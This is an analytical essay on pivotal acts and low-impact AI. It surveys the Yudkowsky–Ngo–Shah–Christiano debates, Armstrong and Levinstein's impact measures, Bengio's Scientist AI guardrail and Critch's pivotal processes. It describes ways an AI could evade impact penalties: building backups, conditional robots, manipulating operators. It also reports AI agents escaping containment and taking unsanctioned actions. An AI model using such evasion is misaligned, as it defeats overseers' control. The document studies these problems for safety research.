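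| Running researchers at high speed | Very high: brain scanning, accurate simulation and very fast computers | Small at first, very large if they succeed | Brain data that could help others to build dangerous AI |
| Strongly enhancing intelligence | High: deep knowledge of genetics or the brain | Small at first if few people are treated, very large later | Medical harm, and possibly faster AI development |
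| Designing nanotechnology | Very high: design of molecular machines | Small until people build the machines, then potentially very large | Weapons and other unplanned uses |
| Solving alignment faster than people | Very high: reasoning about AIs and human wishes | Small until developers use the solution | Hidden flaws, and ideas that also make AI more powerful |
| Proof-only oracle (not pivotal) | High, but only in mathematics | Very small | Possibly more investment in AI |
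| Proving the Riemann hypothesis (not pivotal) | High in mathematics, and reached in 2026 with expert guidance | Very small | Possibly more investment in AI |

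## Would an AI able to carry out such an act be dangerous anyway?

Every candidate act that might be pivotal seems to need an AI of high or very high capability, even if the act would change little at first. Yudkowsky thinks this is unavoidable. He argues that an AI able to stop every rival could also kill everyone, and that only its design keeps it from doing so. A bounded order or an impact penalty restricts what the AI does but doesn't remove that ability.

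### The argument against weak pivotal acts

A weak pivotal act is one that a passively safe AI, too weak to do great harm, could perform. In his 2022 essay Yudkowsky flatly denies that any such act exists. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

| Step | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| A safe but weak AI leaves rivals free to build a dangerous one. | Argued, from the spread of chips and algorithms |
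| If a weak AI could stop the rivals, people could stop them now without it. | Asserted |
| People can't stop them now. | Argued briefly: the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them |
| So the AI must do something that people can't work out how to do themselves. | Follows from the two steps above it, if what people lack is ideas |
| Skills powerful enough for that carry over to other tasks, including deadly ones. | Mostly asserted, with an analogy about driving cars |
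| So the AI will be able to do great harm, and its safety must come from its design, not from weakness. | Follows if the skills that carry over are strong enough to be deadly |

Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for a weak pivotal act, but nobody has named one. This is some evidence that none exists, though few people have looked.

The conclusion does not rule out a task-limited, low-impact AI. Yudkowsky compares a running pivotal AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its engineers maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown. A working impact penalty or off-switch would be one such property. But if the argument is right, the developer can't count on the AI being too weak to do harm if its limits fail. The developer would also have to train the AI on safe tasks and trust that its good behaviour carried over to a far more dangerous one.

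### Could people do it now?

Yudkowsky's quick test for proposals that use a weak AI is to ask why people don't start on the job today. In a 2021 discussion, he and Shah considered an AI that would help alignment researchers with literature reviews. Yudkowsky answered that if this could save the world, somebody should already be spending at least $50 million on human reviewers. He added that if nobody could spend the money usefully, nobody could assemble the data to train a narrow AI reviewer either. Shah conceded that literature reviews were not the main thing to think about.

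Ngo had offered more ambitious candidates when he and Yudkowsky debated the subject that September. He suggested, for example, that an AI could help monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint one without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do little of the work, so people could begin without it (though he asked them not to, because he expected the attempt to backfire). He thought governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work.

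Ngo's other candidate was an AI that produced arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky took this to mean superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst skill to try to make safe. That reading seems hasty, because a demonstration that an AI had deceived its makers could frighten a government by being true and easy to repeat.

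The test is good for identifying tasks that wouldn't matter much even if somebody did them well. But it misses acts that people understand but can't do quickly or cheaply enough. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano says he expects AIs to transform the world because they are fast and cheap to run, well before they understand most things better than people do.

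If a thousand people could copy a strawberry in a hundred years, as guessed, a developer with a three-month lead would need 400,000 people to finish in time, or 40,000 copies of an AI that worked ten times as fast as a person. This assumes that the work divides perfectly and that nobody has to wait for cells to grow. None of these workers would need to be cleverer than a good scientist. People "could do it now" only in the sense that they wouldn't need a new kind of insight.

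A weak AI can therefore add something to what people can already do, but this helps supporters of weak pivotal acts less than it might seem to. Forty thousand fast, skilled AI workers would be powerful together even if each were weak, and they could design a strawberry or a weapon. Rivals a few months behind would soon have the same cheap labour and could use it to resist. Cheaper inspectors don't help if governments refuse to admit them. Speed and low cost help most with work that nobody is trying to prevent, such as research.

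### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Yudkowsky compares the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A training method that finds a good way to drive red cars will find one that also works for blue cars, even if the developer doesn't want that. The developer can try to build an AI that refuses to drive blue cars, but the AI will still know how to drive them.

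Yudkowsky's evidence comes partly from evolution. Natural selection favored early humans who were good at chipping stone handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains later designed nuclear power plants. The brain has regions for vision but none for designing cars. He also recalls a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AIs to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was more general than even Yudkowsky had argued AIs would be.

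*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* interprets the record differently, noting that the systems that succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding were much less general than people had expected. Ngo predicted that this pattern would continue until after AIs had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science. He also thinks human evolution is a poor guide to how AIs will develop, because it involved two pressures that are absent when a developer trains an AI on mathematics. Our ancestors lived in conditions that rewarded seeking power, and every child had to learn most of what its parents knew from scratch, which favoured very flexible learners.

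Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought an AI might become superhuman at formal proofs by combining a vast store of fairly shallow patterns with a separate search program, without learning much about anything else. He said that if aliens promised a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, there would be a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. A pivotal act consisting only of proofs would immediately become his first choice for research, but he didn't know of any.

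He considers science more dangerous than proof because people have to judge the results and because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. If it also plans experiments, it must search for actions with particular consequences, which is much like planning anything else. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider that people had built and run would not need to do that search. Yudkowsky granted that this would be a real reduction in danger, but again saw no pivotal act that such an AI could carry out.

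Ngo saw these as differences of degree, and thought an AI might have just a little of the ability to plan actions in the world. Yudkowsky replied that the amount produced mattered less than the abilities needed to produce any at all. For example, making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been nearly as hard as making millions. This is a serious problem for attempts to make an AI safe by choosing a small act. Copying one strawberry has very little impact, but an AI that can do it may be about as capable as one that can copy a billion.

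Ngo also suggested training an AI on experiments that last for hours or days, so that it would stop working coherently if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky's own list of precautions already included a similar limit, which the operators would raise slowly and no further than the task required. He doubted that training alone would set the limit reliably. As he remembered it, researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), and it then worked on passages of about 4,000.

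A very specialised AI might still be able to carry out a pivotal act if it designed molecular machines the way a beaver builds dams, with no general grasp of the world. One reader of the debate proposed teaching the AI little beyond physics and chemistry, and hiding most of what it would need to know to take over. Yudkowsky replied to the beaver idea, "Perhaps, but not by default". He said that if designing such machines required no kind of thinking beyond that needed for protein folding, people could maybe do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He didn't believe this, but he listed it among the more plausible miracles.

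Yudkowsky said several times in the debate that he couldn't convey his deeper reasons, and Ngo objected that Yudkowsky trusted a single abstraction too much. The claim that powerful skills carry over is therefore well supported for AIs that learn broadly, but much less so for AIs that developers deliberately keep narrow. Keeping an AI narrow takes extra work, though, and a developer in a race may not have time for it.

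### Is the plan itself dangerous?

Ngo suggested that an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out might be much safer than one that acts. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the work, whoever or whatever does it. If an AI designs a deadly molecule, it makes no difference whether the AI emails the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person reads it off the screen and types it in. He also imagined a mindless time machine that outputs whatever instructions will lead to more paperclips. Those instructions could kill everyone, even though nobody meant any harm.

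Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated the debate and restated this point. If a plan for starting a company succeeds virtually every time, it must include ways to recognise competitors, find their weak points and recover from bad luck. Such a plan is alarming whatever its source, because it keeps steering towards its goal when things get in the way. Soares likens it to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target and so must refocus in fog and find its way past mirrors. Operators who press the off-switch or change the AI's instructions are obstacles too, like the fog and mirrors, but they want the plan to overcome every obstacle except their own interventions.

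This makes it harder to satisfy the rule that a task-limited AI's plans must be abortable, because a pivotal plan has to survive sabotage by rivals and still stop when its operators tell it to. The two requirements are compatible, since an army can keep fighting under fire and still obey a ceasefire. Soares accepts that someone with enough mastery could build an AI that meets both, but he doesn't expect to get one by default.

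Ngo was more hopeful. He thought obedience could be as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips, and that training on a lot of data that rewarded obedience might make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky answered that training hard for one thing tends to produce something merely correlated with it. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their goal.

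Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, it would have to think about this so little that it never finished the thought. Ngo also suggested letting the AI output only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that a computer can print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" in perfect safety, but he would want to know why the plan was so hard to find that people hadn't already found it.

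Shah summarised the debate in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). In his version of Yudkowsky's argument, a plan that changes the world requires an AI that forecasts events, anticipates obstacles and searches for ways around them. Developers keep selecting AIs that do impressive things, so they will eventually get AIs that reason like this. But this selection doesn't determine what goals the AIs' plans serve, and most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power.

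Shah agrees that this kind of reasoning is a major source of danger and that developers will build AIs capable of it, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how capable an AI must be before it is deadly. A written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. Having the AI write plans instead of acting therefore raises the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly. Shah thinks there is a fair chance that such precautions would raise it above the level needed for a pivotal act, while Yudkowsky thinks an AI would become deadly before reaching that level. Neither has a way to measure the two levels, and the disagreement may be over a fairly small gap between them.

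After seeing a draft of the summary, Yudkowsky denied that leaving people to carry out the AI's plans would help much. He argued that plans powerful enough for people to save the world with would also be powerful enough for people to do terrible harm with, and that if the plans were too weak for that, the AI would be useless. This argument leaves out the possibility that people could check a powerful plan. Christiano argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a set of instructions for building a molecular machine, which might run to megabytes and place trillions of atoms, so that no person could check what they were all for.

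Each is probably right about some plans. Operators would do well to choose an act whose plan they can follow line by line, but people are also most likely to have found that kind of plan themselves.

A powerful plan does harm only if it is also aimed at something bad, at least when people use it as intended. Shah thinks AIs have a fair chance of ending up with good enough goals even without much alignment work. In a later interview with Wiblin, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, says there is no particularly compelling argument that AIs will have catastrophically wrong goals by default, but that suggestive arguments make it plausible enough to justify a lot of effort to prevent it.

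Even an AI with good goals would not make the plan harmless. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers and how much easier it makes dangerous technologies to create, whether or not any AI goes rogue. For example, if a perfectly faithful AI designed machines that seek out and disable chips, anyone who stole the design might be able to make the machines target something else.

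### How much could limited systems do?

Much of the disagreement is about what happens before any AI can carry out a pivotal act. In the discussion of literature reviews, Yudkowsky complained that optimists speak of AIs that "help with alignment" without saying how, and so can imagine a powerful system when asked about usefulness and a weak one when asked about safety. Shah gave him concrete examples:

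- An AI inspects another AI's neural network, experiments on it and gives its parts names that people can understand.
- An AI rewrites such a network as a readable computer program.
- An AI searches for inputs that would make another AI behave badly, so that its developers can test it or train it further.

These jobs are bounded, and Shah thought an AI could do them without being very general. Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and considered them worth trying. At the usual success rate of 5%, he said, 60 such ideas might yield three that worked. But he expected them to produce clearer evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, with no known way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that searching for bad inputs at least gives developers something to train on. In response to the broader hope, Yudkowsky said that after training in safe settings, an AI's planning ability would carry over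 to dangerous settings but its willingness to accept correction would not. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either result.

Christiano expects limited systems to play a larger role. He thinks AIs will suggest research ideas, spot problems in them and propose changes, starting with small contributions long before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He admits that this doesn't solve the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, AIs may not be able to either. But he thinks it defeats the argument that AIs would quickly improve themselves to a deadly level, since they would be speeding up alignment research as well as the work that makes AIs more capable.

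He also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI that suddenly has to design molecular machines. He expects the first AIs that do impressive engineering to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large projects, with many people involved at first. Since developers select AIs that do impressive work, an AI that hid its abilities would tend to lose out in training. People should therefore have plenty of slightly less capable systems to learn from before any AI can build nanotechnology. AIs trained mainly for research might well become superhuman at research before persuasion.

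None of this identifies a weak pivotal act, but Christiano denies that anyone needs one. He argues that aligned AIs could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and taking up the easy opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. He and critics who want many institutions to share the work think many such contributions could greatly reduce the danger even if none was decisive. Yudkowsky is right that each contribution alone would leave rivals free to build a dangerous AI. Whether all of them together would still do so depends partly on how much easier attack is than defence, since one successful attack might be enough to cause disaster.

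Some people who build these systems side with Christiano. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records the views of eight team members, who were not speaking for the company. In a discussion of the post, one contributor wrote that most of them would probably consider it unlikely that a pivotal act by a small group is necessary.

### A collection of services instead of one mind

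Eric Drexler, whose books on nanotechnology are often cited by supporters of pivotal acts, questions whether a highly capable AI has to be a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build separate AI systems for tasks such as translating a text or designing a part. One of the services would be developing new services. Together, they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, although no single system would pursue its own goal across all fields.

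On this view, an AI can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow job. A translation service works better if it understands medicine, law and jokes, but it doesn't need any goal beyond translating well. Drexler applies the same reasoning to engineering, where a large design project divides into subtasks that don't require an agent, people review the work between subtasks, and competing systems can criticise one another's proposals. He expects that by the time anybody can easily build a powerful self-modifying agent, the world will already have comparably capable services for defence.

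Drexler's proposal answers the analogy of the red and blue cars by relying on the boundaries of the task and on the other systems around the AI, so the AI doesn't have to be unable to drive blue cars. The proposal answers the claim about plans less well. If the services jointly produce a plan for disabling every rival's chips, that plan is as powerful as one from a single mind, and the danger may come from the customer who ordered it. Drexler warns that such services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents, and he says they would mitigate the problem of controlling AGI without solving it.

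### What the systems of 2026 add

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He was less comfortable with an AI designing tiny machines for protein-built factories to make, which he called a different order of problem. He saw how such machines could lead to a pivotal act, but not how a proof of the hypothesis could. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in 2026, which the Lean and Mathlib communities verified, is therefore unsurprising on his view. It is more informative about whether an AI can have such an ability without other abilities.

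The work was bounded, as Ngo and Christiano expected, and a human expert guided it, much as Christiano pictured early AI research. But Claude is far more general than the AI that Ngo and Yudkowsky both imagined in 2021, which might understand mathematics and little else. Other versions of Claude have played text adventures and, in a British government hacking test, taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

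This supports Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, at least as a description of how developers build their strongest AIs today. It doesn't show that mathematical skill produced the other skills, because Anthropic may have trained for them separately. A narrower system might also have found the proof.

The proof also cannot show whether safeguards would hold in an AI strong enough for a pivotal act. Nobody was trying to stop Alpöge and Claude, and their result fell far short of stopping a rival laboratory.

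The proof bears on how AIs become more capable. Soares expected in 2021 that systems built from many shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it, and that the real danger would begin after a fairly sharp change to deeper planning. Shah expected the patterns to become gradually less shallow. Claude had found a different result during an earlier, failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which fits Shah's account slightly better. If progress is gradual, developers can study weaker systems before they build a deadly one. But a sharp change could still come, and the systems studied so far may then be a poor guide to the first one that could carry out a pivotal act.

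## Can low-impact AIs add up to a large, wanted effect?

A developer might avoid asking any single AI for a pivotal act. Several AIs could each do a part that has little impact alone, or AIs could supply knowledge that people act on. The total impact is still as large as before, and each AI's impact penalty stays small only because it leaves out some of that impact. How safe this is depends on which effects the penalty leaves out and whether anyone else checks them.

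### The world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against a world in which it never comes on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the switch-on signal crossing an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of their measure is:

R = max over w of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|

Each w is a full set of answers to millions or billions of questions about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers. R is the largest gap in probability for any set of answers. Only predictable changes count, so if the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then decides a close election, its impact is still low, because nobody could have foreseen which way the breakfast would sway the vote.

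Another version measures impact by how much evidence a future investigator would need to work out whether the AI had ever run. A 19th-century Londoner who left no trace had a low impact by this measure. A pivotal act would fail this test, since an investigator would soon notice that every rival AI project had stopped.

### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong proposed a way around such limits in a 2015 post, *high impact from low impact*, and developed it in the paper with Levinstein. In his example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could stop it but don't know where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not give the coordinates, because saving the Earth is an enormous change. People instead ask one AI for the x-coordinate and another for the y-coordinate. Each AI's goal covers only worlds in which the other's output comes out scrambled.

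Suppose, with invented numbers, that each coordinate has 1,000 possible settings, one of them right, and that a scrambled output is a random setting. The chance of hitting the asteroid is then:

| | y is random | y is correct |
|---|---|---|
| x is random | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| x is correct | 0.1% | 100% |

The x-AI considers only the case in which y is random. In that case, a correct answer raises the chance of a hit from 0.0001% to 0.1%. If the only question about the world is whether the laser hits, R is about 0.001, which is small enough for the x-AI to answer. The y-AI reasons the same way about the case in which x is random. Both give correct answers, and the laser destroys the asteroid. If the x-AI had considered the case in which y is correct, R would have been 0.999 and it would not have answered.

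The trick allows the x-AI to be almost certain that the y-AI is working, because the x-AI's goal gives no weight to worlds where that is true. Armstrong proposes this design because "deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define, whereas a general limit on impact and a false assumption are both easier to define.

However, neither penalty covers the case in which both answers are correct, which is the one that people actually get. One reader of the 2015 post also noted that the x-AI might expect the right y-coordinate to arrive some other way. If it put the chance of that at 10%, R would rise to about 0.1, and it might refuse after all. Another reader pointed out that the x-AI acts as if the asteroid will hit, so it has no reason to avoid damage that the collision would wipe out anyway. For example, it could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, as long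 as it signed up only people who wouldn't ask for their money back before the asteroid was due.

This second problem applies directly to a pivotal act. An AI that assumes the rest of the plan will fail may also expect a rival's AI to destroy the world within a few years. It would then see little harm in actions whose bad effects would come after that.

### Splitting a pivotal plan

Suppose the plan is to disable rivals' chips with small machines. One AI designs the part that recognises a chip, another designs the part that spreads, and each assumes the other's design is nonsense. The recognising part is harmless without a way to spread. But a machine that spreads across the world is a large change even if it carries nothing, so the second AI would refuse to design it. The split works only if each part is useless alone, as a single coordinate is.

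A written plan is easier to divide. One reader suggested extending the trick to a yes-or-no question, Q, whose answer would have a large effect. People pick an unimportant yes-or-no question, H, that only the AIs can answer and whose two answers are equally likely. One AI answers H, and the other reports only whether Q and H have the same answer. Each report is useless alone, but together they give the answer to Q. By using a new H for every bit, people could obtain a whole blueprint as two files that each look like random noise.

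Each file has almost no impact however dangerous the blueprint is, so the AIs' low impact is no evidence that the plan is safe. The method divides only the output, and one of the AIs still has to work out the entire blueprint. If dangerous plans require dangerous thinking, as Yudkowsky argues, splitting the output does not make that AI's thinking any safer.

The two AIs also have no reason to prevent side effects that appear only when the parts work together. The AI that designs the recognising part assumes its machine will never leave the laboratory, so it gains nothing by sparing the chips in a hospital, and somebody else must examine the combined plan. This is manageable for the asteroid, since people know what a good result looks like and the AIs supply only two numbers. Even then, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy warned in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas*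 (2017) that a "correct x coordinate" could be dangerous if the AI had worked out the physics itself, because it might exploit some unintended way of influencing the world. If people already had a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she added, a safe mathematical oracle could solve the problem. The trick therefore seems both most necessary and least safe for problems that people don't understand well.

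In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong identifies what he calls a critical flaw. The x-AI could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the y-AI is off and does something else if it is on. The penalty covers only the case in which the y-AI is off, so the robot could do anything in the real world, where the y-AI is on. Armstrong suggests penalizing the x-AI if a superintelligent observer could tell from its output that the y-AI's state mattered. The robot would then probably behave the same in both cases, and so stay safe in both.

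Armstrong and Levinstein still treat this as an open problem. Their example is a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. The rule is perfectly low-impact when the other AI is off, which is the only case that counts. It looks artificial to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy formal way to distinguish artificial either-or rules from natural ones.

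The scheme also fails if the AIs meet. If two robots can move around and see each other, each would have to act as if the other were inactive while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Keeping AIs apart may be harder than it looked in 2015. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Those agents had no impact penalty of this kind, so the incidents don't test the scheme, but they are a reason not to assume that separate AIs will stay unaware of each other.

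### The backup-AI problem

Armstrong also noticed the opposite error, in which penalties on individual AIs can miss their combined impact. Suppose two AIs share a task, and each will take over all of it if the other stops. Each can reason that if it did nothing, the other would do almost the same things, so its own impact is close to zero, even if the two together have a very large impact.

An AI could create this situation itself. It could build a backup while carrying out one order. This seems harmless because the pair takes the same steps that the AI would have taken alone. By the next order, the AI and its backup both count as low-impact. A designer could make the AI consider how its present actions affect its impact in later tasks, but the AI might then try to influence its operators to give it lower-impact orders.

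People can act as the backup too. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the gas blocked the signal, the designers would probably try again. Everything the AI would have done might then still happen in the world with the AI "off", only a little later.

They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that many small impacts don't add up unnoticed. This works for the backup pair, since an AI that ignores its backup sees that the task gets done only if it acts. But the asteroid trick relies on the same indifference to get a large effect past the penalty:

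| | Impact each AI finds if it assumes the other is working | Impact each AI finds if it assumes the other is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pair (either can do the whole job) | Very small | Large |
| Asteroid pair (each supplies half) | Large | Very small |

A designer could require the impact to be low under both assumptions. That would stop the backup pair, but it would also stop the laser. The measure doesn't distinguish a wanted total effect from an unwanted one, so getting a pivotal act out of low-impact AIs means leaving out the check that would catch a harmful combination. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch, and they warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.

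Turner hoped for a measure without this gap, under which the combined impact of several AIs would never exceed the sum of their separate allowances. The asteroid pair breaks that rule, with impacts of about 0.001 each and nearly 1 together. A measure that kept the rule would protect against accidents, but it would make splitting the work pointless. If a pivotal act had a trillion times the impact of making a paperclip, it would need at least a trillion paperclip-sized allowances.

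### AIs that only supply knowledge

The simplest way to get a large effect from a low-impact AI is to exempt the effects of its answer from the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing the world in which the AI sends a given message with one in which a random source happens to send the same message. This penalizes the AI for anything else it does, such as escaping or seizing resources, but not for what its message leads people to do. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that this doesn't make the message safe.

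In a more careful version, people exempt a success, rather than a message, from the low-impact requirement. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and after a year people announce whether that stock did best. The world in which the AI's advice succeeds must closely resemble one in which a random pick succeeds, as it would once in a thousand tries. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI to a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway.

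The proposal calls for the lucky case, in which random advice brings about the announced outcome, not to be too rare. This is a serious obstacle for a pivotal act. Suppose the announcement is "no rival has built a dangerous AI in ten years". Random advice would almost never bring this about, so in most of the comparison worlds something else stopped the rivals, perhaps a war that destroyed the chip factories. An AI that made the real world resemble those worlds would count as low-impact.

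Turner suggested a more modest use. He thought a good limit on impact might make useful technical oracles possible, perhaps with only part of the remaining theory solved. These oracles could help people work out how to give an AI good values or keep it correctable. They could contribute much more than the proof-only oracle because they would provide ideas as well as verdicts. Turner admitted that using them would not count as low-impact on a naive measure.

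### Who causes what people do with an answer?

In a later discussion, somebody asked Turner whether the idea of low impact breaks down when an AI helps with experiments whose results people eventually use to build a high-impact AI. Turner thought it didn't, because by the end of the experiments the AI hasn't changed how well people can achieve their goals. If people then build something with a high impact, that seemed to Turner to be "on us".

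Another participant objected that the answer depends on how the AI models people. If the AI treats them as able to take any physically possible action, they could have typed out the right blueprint by luck before the AI supplied it, so the blueprint adds nothing to their abilities and has zero impact. If it instead predicts what people will actually do, the impact is large, because they would never have found the blueprint alone and will now build it. The participant thought that an AI judging its own actions would consider its predictions of people's behaviour. Turner replied that he was explaining what low impact means, not how an AI should calculate it.

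His view is reasonable for some kinds of knowledge. If an AI reports the melting point of a metal and somebody uses the figure in a weapon years later, few people would call the weapon the AI's doing. His view is much less convincing if the AI supplies a complete design to users who have already promised to build it. A pivotal act would be closer to the second case, because the operators would ask for the plan in order to carry it out. Having people do the building doesn't reduce the total impact, though it gives them a chance to refuse if they understand the plan.

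Making an AI responsible for its users' reactions also has a drawback. An AI that takes those reactions into account can withhold a disastrous plan, but it also has a motive to word its answers so that people react the way it prefers. If it ignored their reactions, it would have nothing to gain from manipulating anyone, but it might hand over a disastrous plan without warning.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this dilemma by separating the part of the system that makes predictions from the part that decides whether to release them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes their original 2025 proposal as a world model that forms theories, combined with an engine that answers questions and states its uncertainty. The system would not plan or act in pursuit of goals. It could speed up research and serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of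 other AIs.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal safety argument. Their Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data separate "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers, so training should not teach it to steer them, though it may still predict what they will do.

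The guardrail uses those predictions. For a harmful event H, which people choose, it calculates:

Δ = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if it is withheld

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system gives no answer. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of "on" with "off", but it applies to one answer at a time and counts only one kind of harm. It treats releasing an answer as an act, and people's responses as part of that act's effect.

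Whether the guardrail would release a pivotal plan depends on the choice of H. If H is "a hostile AI destroys the world", a good plan lowers the chance of H and passes. But one of the paper's examples of H is a single actor holding economic, computational or political resources beyond a set limit. A plan that let one laboratory shut down all the others would probably put that laboratory over the limit. The calculation also assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice. The paper says that situations in which silence is itself risky need a separate analysis, and people who want a pivotal act believe they are in such a situation.

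Small effects can add up here too. Suppose the chance of H starts at 1%, the threshold is 0.1, and each answer adds 0.09 to the log-odds of H. Every answer passes, but if the effects simply add, 50 answers raise the chance of H to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work. Their guarantee also covers only a single Predictor. A plan split between AIs would require several interacting Predictors to be safe together, which they have not yet shown.

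Some predictions affect whether they come true. If the system forecast that a treaty on AI chips would hold, governments might sign it and make the forecast true, while a forecast of failure might also be self-fulfilling. Both answers would be honest, and choosing between them could decide the outcome. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate code with explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. The Predictor then doesn't make the choice, but the system as a whole still has a large impact.

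Their main theorem concerns hidden goals:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × S

S is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The paper argues that S is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its rough illustration, a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence. Nobody can calculate C or S directly, and although experiments could show that S is too large, they couldn't prove that it is small enough.

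There is no finished Scientist AI to test yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AIs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested other guardrails that predict consequences and found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily make AI agents safer. Using predictions to block actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The method could also reduce the number of tasks completed and cost much more to run.

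Even a perfect Predictor would leave part of the problem with its users. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. A group that used the Predictor's honest answers to carry out a pivotal act would therefore be relying on its own judgment about whether the act was right.

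## Could many parties reach the same result without a single act?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that it is dangerous for a single group even to plan a pivotal act, and that many institutions acting separately could make the world safe at less risk. Under his proposal, each limited AI would help with one part of a large effort, so none would have to carry out a pivotal act.

### Why planning a pivotal act could backfire

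Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that any AI able to stop every rival would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky infers that somebody has to stop them with a strong AI, but Critch thinks no single institution should try, because anything that powerful is too dangerous to put in one institution's hands.

Suppose other laboratories learn that laboratory X plans to burn all the world's GPUs. They will worry that X will destroy the world by mistake, and some will hurry to perform a pivotal act first. X's plan then speeds up the race it was meant to end, even if X never carries it out. X would also need staff willing to break property laws and cross borders to wreck other companies' equipment. X would have reason to fear these employees, since people who would do that for the greater good might also steal the AI on a thumb drive. Critch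 wrote that, thankfully, no successful laboratory was aiming to carry out a pivotal act alone.

The argument depends on rivals finding out about the plan, because a secret plan wouldn't frighten anyone until it leaked. Secrecy would also make the staff even harder to trust. Laboratories already race for money and prestige, and nobody knows how much faster fear would make them go.

Critch still wants the world to change course, and he calls that change a "pivotal outcome". His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the emitters, built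 them and installed them in different countries. Critch expects the process to be safer because it happens piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to fear that one group is about to change the whole world. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume that the finished system would work.

### Who would enforce it?

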